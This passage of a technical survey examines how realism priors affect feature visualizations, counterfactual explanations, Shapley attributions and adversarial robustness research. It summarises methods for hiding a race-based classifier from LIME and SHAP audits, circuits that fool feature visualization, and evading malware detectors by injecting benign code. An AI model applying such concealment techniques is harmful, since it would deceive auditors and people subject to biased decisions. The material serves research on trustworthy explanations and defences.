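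In a related experiment, Engstrom and colleagues changed one photograph until a network's internal activations nearly matched those for a second, unrelated photograph. The result still looked like the first photograph when they used the ordinary network, but looked like the second when they used the adversarially trained one.

These results show that an unrestricted search can produce recognizable patterns. Because the search had no prior, the patterns can't have come from one, and the match with real photographs suggests that the units also respond to them in ordinary use. But the pictures explain only the adversarially trained network. They can't be used to interpret an ordinary network of the same design, which may rely on other patterns.

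Adversarial training does not prevent manipulation either. Geirhos and colleagues' detector had never seen pictures from an adversarially trained network, but it still separated them from photographs with 99.19 percent accuracy. Silent units also worked, though they lowered the network's accuracy from 63.9 to 63.8 percent.

### Strange patterns that a model uses

Another reply is that a pattern that looks like noise may be something the model relies on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

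average of min y · f(x + δ) > 0, over the allowed changes δ

If the average is 0.3 and the attacker can always shift f by 0.5 in the wrong direction, the worst-case average is −0.2. The feature helps classify ordinary images but is not robust.

To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly, until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary test photographs with good accuracy. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help identify cats in real photographs.

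The experiment shows that a pattern can make no sense to people and still not be an artifact. It used slightly altered photographs, not images synthesized from noise, so it does not show that the strange patterns in feature visualizations are useful features. Each pattern has to be tested separately. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features.

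People can also partly interpret some images that look like nonsense. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw images made to fool classifiers and guessed which label the classifier had given. For most of the images, they chose correctly more often than chance.

### Checks for artifacts

No single check finds every artifact, but they fail in different circumstances:

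| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the architecture | Added detectors and silent units | Manipulation by fine-tuning |
| Compare the picture with many photographs that activate the unit strongly | A picture unrelated to the unit's response, such as the penguin | Manipulation of both kinds of image; things that always occur together |
| Compare activations in earlier layers | A picture that reaches the unit by an unusual route | A realistic cow in the picture for a grass unit |
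| Repeat the search with other starting points and priors | Properties that depend on one setting | A response to synthesized images in general |
| Remove the pattern from real photographs and measure the activation | Patterns that do not affect the response | Patterns that are hard to remove cleanly |

Repeating the search with different settings can fail to expose a misleading picture. When Geirhos and colleagues switched off the random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, the pictures looked substantially different, but the detector in the fooling circuit detected them just as reliably. A misleading picture of a donut could therefore keep appearing across many variations of the search.

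People's confidence cannot replace these checks. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features of six vision models and to point to where a feature would respond in a new image. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them.

Removing the pattern from photographs is the most direct test because it measures the property that defines an artifact. It works best on photographs in which the pattern occurs naturally, since adding a strange texture may itself take the image off-distribution. Covering a region with a patch can do the same, and a fixed square may hide too much or too little. Covering an equally large region elsewhere in the same photograph and comparing the results helps separate the effect of losing the pattern from the effect of the patch.

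## Whether a realism prior hides what the model does

A realism prior can leave out something the model responds to, as well as add artifacts to an optimized input. This omission matters most in explanations of single decisions, because the person who receives the explanation may act on it.

### A reason the generator never produces

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant one point for each $1,000 of income, adds 40 points if the application has a tick in a "staff referral" box, and approves the loan at 80 points. The box is left over from an old promotion, and only one past application in a thousand has it ticked. The model rejects an applicant who earns $50,000 and has no tick. The bank then searches for counterfactual explanations using a generator trained on past applications, which always leaves the box empty.

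Every counterfactual now makes the same change, raising the applicant's income to $80,000. The change is plausible, meaning that the result looks like real data, because many applicants earn that much. It is also valid, because the model would approve the changed application. But it is not faithful, meaning that it does not reflect what the model responds to. With the box ticked, the same applicant would have got the loan on $50,000. A second model that ignored the box would produce the same counterfactuals, so an auditor could not use them to tell the two models apart.

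Changing a classifier's decision is weak evidence that a counterfactual is faithful to the classifier. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to alter an image of a handwritten 9 so that the same classifier would label it a 7. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original, one looked like an adversarial example, and the one made with a generative model looked much more like a real 7. The classifier gave all three a very high probability of being a 7.

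### A penalty on distance

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the basic method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. For an input x and a desired score y′, it minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here λ multiplies the error in the score, and the method raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance d keeps x′ near the original but does not measure realism.

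They tried the method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They looked for the smallest change to a student's data that would make the network predict an average grade. When they measured change by squared Euclidean distance, the method proposed values for race such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it proposed grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4, because the distance treated a one-point change in grades the same as a one-point change in exam score, although exam scores vary much more. They then divided each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its spread, and added up the absolute values. With this distance, the method left grade-point averages unchanged. For one black student, it found that the network would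 have predicted an average grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

Nobody can act on that explanation, but it shows that the prediction depended on race, even though the value of 0.3 is meaningless. A rule that freezes race because applicants can't change it would have hidden this finding. Race stayed the same in the final counterfactuals for white students, but Wachter and colleagues warn that an unchanged attribute may still have influenced the decision.

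### Latent codes and paths through real data

*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called REVISE. It encodes a person's record with a variational autoencoder, then changes the latent code by gradient descent until the decoded record gets the desired decision. A penalty keeps the decoded record close to the original.

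Joshi and colleagues compared REVISE with an older method that has no model of the data, using records of credit-card clients. For one client whom the classifier expected to default, the older method's counterfactual raised the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changed the client's marital status. REVISE spread its changes over more fields. But when it was used to explain a neural network, its counterfactual had a latest bill of 2,060 and a largest bill over the last six months of 1,549. Joshi and colleagues point out the contradiction and suggest searching over the record itself, with explicit constraints. A generator can therefore hide the reason for a model's prediction and still produce an invalid input.

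Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, require both the end point and the route to it to be realistic. They object to advice such as telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary, which may be impossible without new skills first. Their method connects nearby records in the training data and gives each connection the cost

−log p̂(midpoint) · distance

where p̂ is an estimate of the data's density. For the same distance, a step through a region with an estimated density of 0.01 costs 6.6 times as much as one through a region with a density of 0.5. The method keeps only end points that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie in dense enough regions, then finds the cheapest path to one of them. Users can delete connections they would not accept, such as those that involve a divorce.

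The end point is a real record, so this is a very strong realism prior. The model only determines which records qualify as end points, because paths are scored using the data alone. The method therefore gives the same explanations for any two models that approve the same training records with enough confidence, however differently they treat other applications. In the bank example, a density threshold could exclude the few records with a tick.

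*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines a variational autoencoder with hard rules from experts and soft rules inferred from the data. The rules can make the advice more feasible, but they cannot restore a cue that the autoencoder never produces.

### Counterfactual images from diffusion models

For photographs, a distance penalty alone tends to give adversarial examples, so most recent methods use a diffusion model. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that this solves only part of the problem, because a change can stay on the data manifold and still exploit a local quirk of the classifier that reflects little of its general behaviour. Their method trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient through the diffusion model, stopping once the original classifier changes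 its decision.

This relies on a different definition of faithfulness. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful only if the change is plausible and the classifier responds strongly to it. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026), which extends the approach to graphs, also tests whether most inputs near the counterfactual receive the new decision, and whether the change depends on robust features rather than on noise in one model's weights. These tests are sensible for finding a model's main reasons, but they are a poor guide for a developer looking for quirks, because they treat a quirk in one model's weights as noise even though it is part of how that model behaves.

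*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* criticizes recent methods for also needing a second, adversarially robust classifier. The pictures these methods produce may partly show what that second classifier responds to. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) argues more broadly that diffusion-based counterfactuals often do not match the decision logic of the model they are meant to explain.

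One remedy is to check each proposed reason against the original classifier. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, start from a dictionary of directions in an image model's internal representation. They move a photograph's representation along one direction, turn it back into an image with a diffusion decoder, and count how often this changes the classifier's decision. They used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions to test a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. Besides parts of the cars, the highest-ranked directions included graffiti and a view down receding railway tracks, which had 40 confirmed changes of decision.

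They then retrained the classifier with counterfactuals for the tracks. Its average accuracy over the four combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4 to 97.2 percent, which removed about a fifth of its errors. The check gives good evidence that the classifier used the tracks, but it can't reveal a cue that has no direction in the dictionary or that the decoder can't generate.

### Taking the realism term from the model

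Altmeyer and colleagues avoid a separate generator. They call a counterfactual plausible if it could be a sample from p(x | y), the true distribution of inputs in the desired class y. It is faithful if it could be a sample from the distribution that the classifier itself implies,

p_θ(x | y) ∝ exp(f_y(x))

where f_y is the classifier's logit for that class, its raw score before conversion into a probability. To draw samples, they start from a random input and repeatedly take a small step up the gradient of the logit, adding noise each time. The average distance from a counterfactual to these samples is its unfaithfulness, and the average distance to real examples of the class is its implausibility.

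Their method, ECCCo, minimizes

classification loss + λ₁ · distance from the original − λ₂ · f_y(x) + λ₃ · uncertainty

The last term uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's output into a set of plausible labels. The penalty grows with the size of the set. A variant, ECCCo+, searches only along the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most.

Altmeyer and colleagues ran tests on eight datasets. The table shows results on the tabular California Housing dataset for two classifiers, an ordinary ensemble of neural networks and an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to generate the data as well as classify them. Lower values are better throughout.

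| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Joint energy: unfaithfulness | Joint energy: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Distance penalty | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo was 7 percent less unfaithful than REVISE but more than three times as implausible. Results for this kind of classifier were similar on Give Me Some Credit, a credit dataset. For the joint energy models, REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo despite using a separate generator. On handwritten digits, the differences in faithfulness were tiny. On a simple network, for example, ECCCo scored 0.243 and REVISE scored 0.248.

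The results support the claim that plausibility and faithfulness diverge when a model has learned the data poorly. But the comparison favours ECCCo because ECCCo maximizes the same logit that defines the samples in the faithfulness measure. A deeper problem with the definition is that two classifiers can give the same probabilities for every input and still have different "faithful" counterfactuals. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between logits, but it multiplies p_θ(x | y) by exp(g(x)), up to a constant. Training constrains g(x) more in joint energy models because it also fits the logits to the data.

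Developers can also change the model instead of the explanation. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses counterfactuals during training so that the model's faithful explanations become plausible too. This may produce a better model, but it does not explain one already in use.

### True to the model or true to the data

A parallel dispute concerns feature attribution, which assigns each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. One popular method, the Shapley value from game theory, adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the expected prediction over all possible orders. The dispute is about what to assume for the features not yet added. The observational version draws them from their distribution given the features already added, so the inputs stay realistic. The interventional version ignores the correlation between the two groups, which can create impossible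 combinations.

For example, the model f = x₁ ignores a second feature, x₂. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). The interventional version gives all the credit to x₁. In the observational version, knowing only x₂ raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.8, so the credit for x₂ is 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. On average, x₂ gets 0.4 of the credit even though the model never uses it, and x₁ gets the remaining 0.6.

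Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version of Shapley values depends on the purpose, and that a refused loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model. They trained a linear model on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values and set the top features to their average values. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more than the other ranking did. But the test favours the interventional version by design, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is the change that the test produces. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the others.

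A biologist may care more about the process behind the data than about the model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Observational values identified more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they spread credit across each group. Interventional values did about as well when the model itself spread its weights over correlated genes, and fitting that model took seconds instead of six hours.

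Observational values can also help reveal a proxy. If a bank removes race from its model but keeps features that predict it, these values can still attribute part of the model's output to race. This helps detect indirect discrimination, but it misleads anyone who reads the values as a list of the model's inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial.

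### Unrealistic probes can hide bias too

The dispute might suggest that the most faithful explanation is one with no realism prior at all. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, show why this is wrong. LIME and SHAP are two common attribution methods that alter an input many times and observe how the prediction changes. LIME fits a simple linear model to the results, while SHAP estimates Shapley values. Many of the altered inputs are unlike any real record, so a dishonest developer can train a detector for them and deploy

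e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

where f is biased and ψ is harmless. The construction resembles the fooling circuit for feature visualization.

Slack and colleagues tested this attack on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, using an f that decided only by race and a harmless ψ that used a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every test record, although the classifier still decided every real record by race. In one example, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0.

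SHAP was harder to fool. The attack stopped race from ranking first for 84 percent of records, but 9 percent of the classifier's decisions then differed from those of f. On a dataset about crime in US communities, the attack succeeded for every record but changed a quarter of the decisions. Hiding the bias from SHAP therefore also made the classifier somewhat less biased in practice.

Unrealistic inputs can mislead even when they show how the model really behaves. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, study methods that explain a text classifier by removing words. A common objection is that the classifier's confidence may drop because the input is strange, not because the word is missing. Hase and colleagues reply that for a given trained model there is no ambiguity, since replacing the word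 did change the prediction. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. If training never included the mask token that replaces a word, the model's response to it depends largely on factors such as the random starting weights.

To solve this, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also made the models seem harder to explain. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues measured how much confidence a model loses when it is given only the words that an explanation selects. Even a random search found selections that left ordinary models 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. The selections it found for the retrained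 models lowered confidence by 15.4 points. The ordinary models had seemed easy to explain partly because fragments pushed their confidence to extremes.

Making the replacements more realistic, by filling the gaps with likely words from a language model, often reduced accuracy by over 10 points more than the best alternative, such as a mask token. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are further off-distribution, but a likely word can also lower accuracy by adding false evidence. In "the film was ___", both "wonderful" and "terrible" are realistic, but either one would give the classifier information that was not in the original text.

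### The argument against strong priors

The case against realism priors has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation should describe the model.
2. A realism prior adds information from somewhere else.
3. A strong prior therefore makes an explanation less faithful.

The first premise holds for loan applicants and developers, but not for the biologist. It doesn't settle which of the model's behaviour the explanation should cover. Defenders of priors reply that nobody asked how the model behaves on impossible inputs. If no application can have a negative grade-point average, an applicant loses nothing when the explanation ignores how the model would treat one.

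This is a good reply for impossible inputs, but a generator also leaves out rare ones. An applicant can tick the referral box, for example, and a dishonest one might well do so. Impossible inputs can also reveal how a model treats possible ones, as the race value of 0.3 did. Slack and colleagues' classifier shows that such inferences can fail, so they need to be checked on real records.

The second premise is true of learned generators, but less so of simple rules. Requiring race to be 0 or 1 excludes meaningless answers without indicating which feature matters. A learned generator can add details of its own, such as the grass under a lawn mower. A better generator may make the problem harder to notice. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains models of time series, reports that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness while making the measure less meaningful. Its generator was poorly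 calibrated on the data where its explanations scored best.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because outside information makes an explanation less faithful only if it changes which reasons the search returns. REVISE matched ECCCo on joint energy models, whose learned data distribution was presumably close to the generator's. Faithfulness should suffer most when the model relies on a feature that the generator treats as noise or never produces. Developers can test for this by training a model to use a known cue, such as the referral box, and checking whether the method finds it.

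### Acting on an explanation and looking for bugs

A loan applicant needs a change that they can make and that the bank's actual model will accept. Frozen fields, validity rules, a feasible path and a choice of several counterfactuals all help. The model should also approve the changed application with confidence. Poyiadzi and colleagues warn that an applicant approved on an uncertain prediction may then default. For this purpose, a counterfactual can safely leave out the referral box, but not the income requirement.

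To find bugs, a developer needs to see the reasons for a model's decisions that a search limited to realistic inputs would discard. The developer should let the search change race, age and leftover fields, and should run it both with and without the generator. If the search without the generator finds a cue that the generator never produces, the developer can edit that cue in real records and see whether the decisions change. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that it matters more for a counterfactual to expose the feature a classifier uses than to look good.

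An applicant may also need this second kind of explanation. Wachter and colleagues write that an explanation can help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. "You would have been approved if you were white" is useless as advice, but it could be the strongest evidence in a complaint.

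## Whether robustness findings carry over to realistic inputs

A developer who finds a model's weaknesses by searching for errors will usually want to fix them, often by adding the optimized inputs to the training data. If those inputs are unrealistic, the model may not fail on realistic inputs too, and training on the unrealistic ones may not make it more reliable on realistic ones.

If a model makes no errors on a set that contains every realistic input, it necessarily makes no errors on realistic inputs. An error found by searching the set is a realistic weakness only if the input itself is realistic. In research on images, the usual set contains all versions of a photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a few brightness levels. This set includes noise that no camera would produce and leaves out photographs of the same object from other angles, so only experiments can show whether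 results for it carry over.

### Pixel attacks and code attacks

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) compared two attacks on small image classifiers. The pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The code attack changed each value of an image's latent code by up to 0.3, and a generator turned the new code back into an image. Each class had its own generator so that the image would keep its true label. The code attack's changes looked like meaningful edits, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

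Three of their datasets contained real images: handwritten characters, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces. They made the fourth, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which they shifted, slanted, resized and rotated at random. Because they knew how each FONTS image was generated, they could search for the nearest image to any altered one that the same process could produce. For images altered by the pixel attack, this was almost always the original, which means the attack had moved them in a direction almost perpendicular to the data manifold.

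Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training data reduced both the test error and the success rate of the code attack, but had little effect on the success rate of the pixel attack. The link between test error and the code attack was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to inaccurate generators. They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially the same as accuracy on new data.

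This claim is too strong as a general rule. A code attack searches for the worst image near each test image, whereas test error measures how often the classifier gets ordinary images wrong. On the artificial spheres described earlier, an almost perfectly accurate network still had errors close to typical points. But the experiment does show that, for a given classifier design, the success of a pixel attack is a poor guide to the error rate on ordinary images.

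### Training on each attack

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested whether training on one attack protects against the other. They trained StyleGAN on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, then replaced each photograph with the closest image StyleGAN could produce. Every image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, lies exactly on StyleGAN's manifold. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran similar tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier labelled correctly.

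| Dataset | Trained on | Unaltered images | Pixel attack | Code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary images | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| MNIST | Pixel attacks | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| MNIST | Code attacks | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 |
| MNIST | Both attacks | 98.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel attacks | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Code attacks | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
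| CIFAR-10 | Both attacks | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | Ordinary images | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | Pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | Code attacks | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | Both attacks | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

Training on pixel attacks gave little protection against code attacks, and training on code attacks gave almost none against pixel attacks. Training on both worked about as well against each attack as training on that attack alone, except against the code attack on On-Manifold ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues also list ImageNet results, but all except one of the numbers match Lin and colleagues' table, so they are not independent confirmation.

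To explain the pattern, Xiao and colleagues use a simplified model in which the data in each class follow a normal distribution. The classifier weights each direction by the difference between the class means, divided by the variance v. Training on attacks of limited size in input space makes the classifier behave as if each variance were larger by a factor of

½ + 1/(Lv) + √(¼ + 1/(Lv))

where L is smaller for stronger attacks. In the two-coordinate example from the beginning, a has a variance of 1 and b has a variance of 0.0001. With L = 100, the factor is 1.02 for a and about 110 for b. The classifier nearly stops relying on b but relies on a as much as before, and a code attack moves mainly along a. Training on code attacks multiplies both variances by the same factor, so the classifier still relies on b as much as before relative to a, and a pixel attack can still exploit b.

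Results differ on whether training on code attacks improves accuracy on unaltered images. Lin and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 74.7 to 78.1 percent, and Stutz and colleagues also saw an improvement, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 91.8 to 78.9 percent. The quality of the generator may explain the difference. The generator can produce every image in On-Manifold ImageNet, which need not be true of CIFAR-10 photographs, and Stutz and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as their generators became less accurate. The attacks also differed in strength, which may explain part of the difference.

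The two papers also disagree about which attack is stronger. Stutz and colleagues found errors on the manifold much harder to obtain, whereas Xiao and colleagues report that on-manifold attacks succeed more often. Xiao and colleagues' table supports their claim for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier but not for the MNIST one. In any case, a limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel isn't comparable with a limit of 0.1 per code value.

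For a fairer test, Xiao and colleagues gave both attacks the same limit on the total change. An attack along the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 12 percent, compared with 22 percent for the 500 directions in which they vary least. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) used a local estimate of the manifold and found the opposite: attacks off the manifold needed significantly smaller changes than attacks along it. The choice of 500 directions may explain the conflict. About 98 directions account for 90 percent of the variance in CIFAR-10, so images hardly vary along most of the 500, and an attack that uses those directions may also move images off the manifold.

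Pixel training helps more against some other attacks. Lin and colleagues tested seven kinds of optimized distortion that none of the classifiers had seen in training. With artificial snow, accuracy was 0.1 percent for the ordinary classifier, 46.4 percent after training on pixel attacks, 28.4 percent after training on code attacks and 51.2 percent after training on both. Training on both was best against all seven distortions, but with a different training method, training on both was slightly worse than pixel training alone against two of six distortions.

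### Attacks made with diffusion models

*NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which is a newer and better generator for attackers than StyleGAN, to create images that resemble the natural photographs classifiers mislabel. Training on adversarial examples gave classifiers no meaningful protection against these images, so the gap that Lin and colleagues found with StyleGAN persists with diffusion models.

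The newer attacks can also reveal more about other models because they transfer better. An attack transfers if inputs optimized against one model also fool another. In the *NatADiff* experiments, two standard pixel attacks transferred least, probably because they rely on small regions around each photograph where the model makes errors, and these regions differ between architectures. *TRAIL* (2025) adjusts a diffusion model during the attack, with one loss for fooling the classifier and another for keeping the image realistic. Its images transferred much better than those of earlier methods, which the paper attributes to a closer match with natural images.

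A weakness found with realistic images may therefore be better evidence about a model that the researcher can't inspect. But an image can also fool many classifiers because its correct label is debatable, so people still need to check the labels.

### Feature vectors that match no program

Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel directly. Malware detectors usually work on a list of features extracted from a program, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. An attacker can calculate which change to this list would fool the detector, but there may be no working program with those features.

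Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains these lists, from the problem space, which contains the programs themselves. An attack in the problem space has to meet four requirements:

- The attacker must be able to make the change automatically, for example by adding code.
- The program must still do what the attacker wants.
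- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive processing such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting these requirements often changes other features too. If x is the original feature vector and δ the intended change, the altered program has the features x + δ + η, where η is the side effect. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of a program's features and flags any total above 0. A malicious app scores 1.0, and adding a feature with a weight of −1.2 would lower its score to −0.2. But if the code for that feature also needs a permission and a library with weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the app scores 0.3 and the detector still flags it.

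Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real program can evade a detector only if an attack exists in the feature space, within constraints that every altered program obeys. A detector that is robust to all feature vectors within those constraints is therefore also robust to real altered programs. A weakness in the feature space may not carry over to real programs, because there may be no program with the required features. It does carry over if the attacker can make every allowed feature change exactly in a real program.

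Attacks on real programs are still practical. Pierazzi and colleagues copied working pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. The resulting apps evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it, and each took only minutes to produce. *REPLICANT* (2026), a newer study of such attacks, still treats the gap between features and programs as a central problem. It describes training on adversarial examples as one of the few defences that have consistently worked in tests.

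*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that earlier proofs of robustness to small feature changes offer little reassurance, because a program can change a great deal and remain just as harmful. One alternative is a detector whose malware score never falls when a program gains features, so adding harmless code cannot hide malware. The paper notes that an earlier detector of this type was significantly worse at detecting malware.

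### Cheap training examples in three domains

Realistic attacks can be slow to run. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that in malware tests, a realistic example took 45.3 seconds to generate and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds. The researchers asked whether training a model on unrealistic examples could protect it against realistic ones.

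For text, the low-compute attack misspelled words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", and the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms. For network traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers, the low-compute attack was projected gradient ascent without validity rules, and the realistic attack kept related features consistent. For malware, the realistic attack altered Windows programs and ran them in an isolated environment to check that they still worked. The table shows percent accuracy under the realistic attack.

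| Task | No hardening | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on examples that took little compute to generate gave full protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. The validity of the examples does not explain these differences. None of the botnet examples generated this way obeyed the validity rules, yet they protected as well as the realistic ones. For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried a feature-space attack whose examples all obeyed the known rules, and training on them slightly reduced accuracy, to 75.8 percent.

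They explain the results by how closely the low-compute attack resembled the realistic one. They measured the cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes to the input, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. They also divided the length of each change by the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class. For malware, this ratio averaged 0.02 for the low-compute gradient attack and 42.26 for the realistic attack, so the gradient attack's examples stayed far from the region that the realistic attack reached.

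The direction and length of the changes cannot fully explain the protection. The two text attacks were closely matched on both, but training on the unrealistic one protected only partially. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that the synonym attack reached a wider range of the model's internal representations. On the Neris traffic, the realistic changes were about four times as long as the unrealistic ones, yet protection was complete. Both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training on either could teach the detector not to be fooled by that feature.

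The 100 percent scores warrant some caution because the realistic botnet attack follows gradients, so it may have stalled on the hardened networks, and the Rbot detector performed poorly even without an attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if examples that take little compute to generate do not help on a small scale, they will not help at any scale. This is plausible but not established, since they tried only four times as many examples, for text and malware.

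### Who needs small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real attackers who would have to make changes too small to notice, and found no convincing example. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally has to keep it watchable, but viewers will accept obvious cropping. Spammers and malware authors need their message or program to work, but can build it from scratch. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag.

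No one had broken a particular classifier for handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.3, but its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker could change the background freely and left the digit alone. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the model.

A defence can make an attacker's job easier if it increases ordinary errors, because the attacker can submit unaltered images until the model misclassifies one. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. He argued that attackers care about how easy errors are to find and repeat, and that developers should weight accuracy with and without an attack by how often they expect attacks.

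In the CIFAR-10 results above, the benefit of pixel training depends heavily on the attack. Pixel training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 11.1 points and raises it under the pixel attack by 44.8 points. It therefore reduces the total number of errors only if more than 11.1/(11.1 + 44.8), or about 20 percent, of inputs are pixel attacks. Under the code attack it raises accuracy by only 5.1 points, so more than about 68 percent of inputs would have to be code attacks.

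Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defend testing models with pixel changes limited to a small size. They agree that this limit does not match real threats, but they value its precision. They also argue that a model which fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, so solving the simpler problem is useful. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, likewise calls this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient.

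The case for a precise definition is strong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that three papers had shown to be weaker than reported, and showing this would have been much harder with a vague definition. The claim that failures carry over holds for attackers who can make small pixel changes as well as larger ones, such as someone uploading an image file, but not for a malware author who cannot produce the required features.

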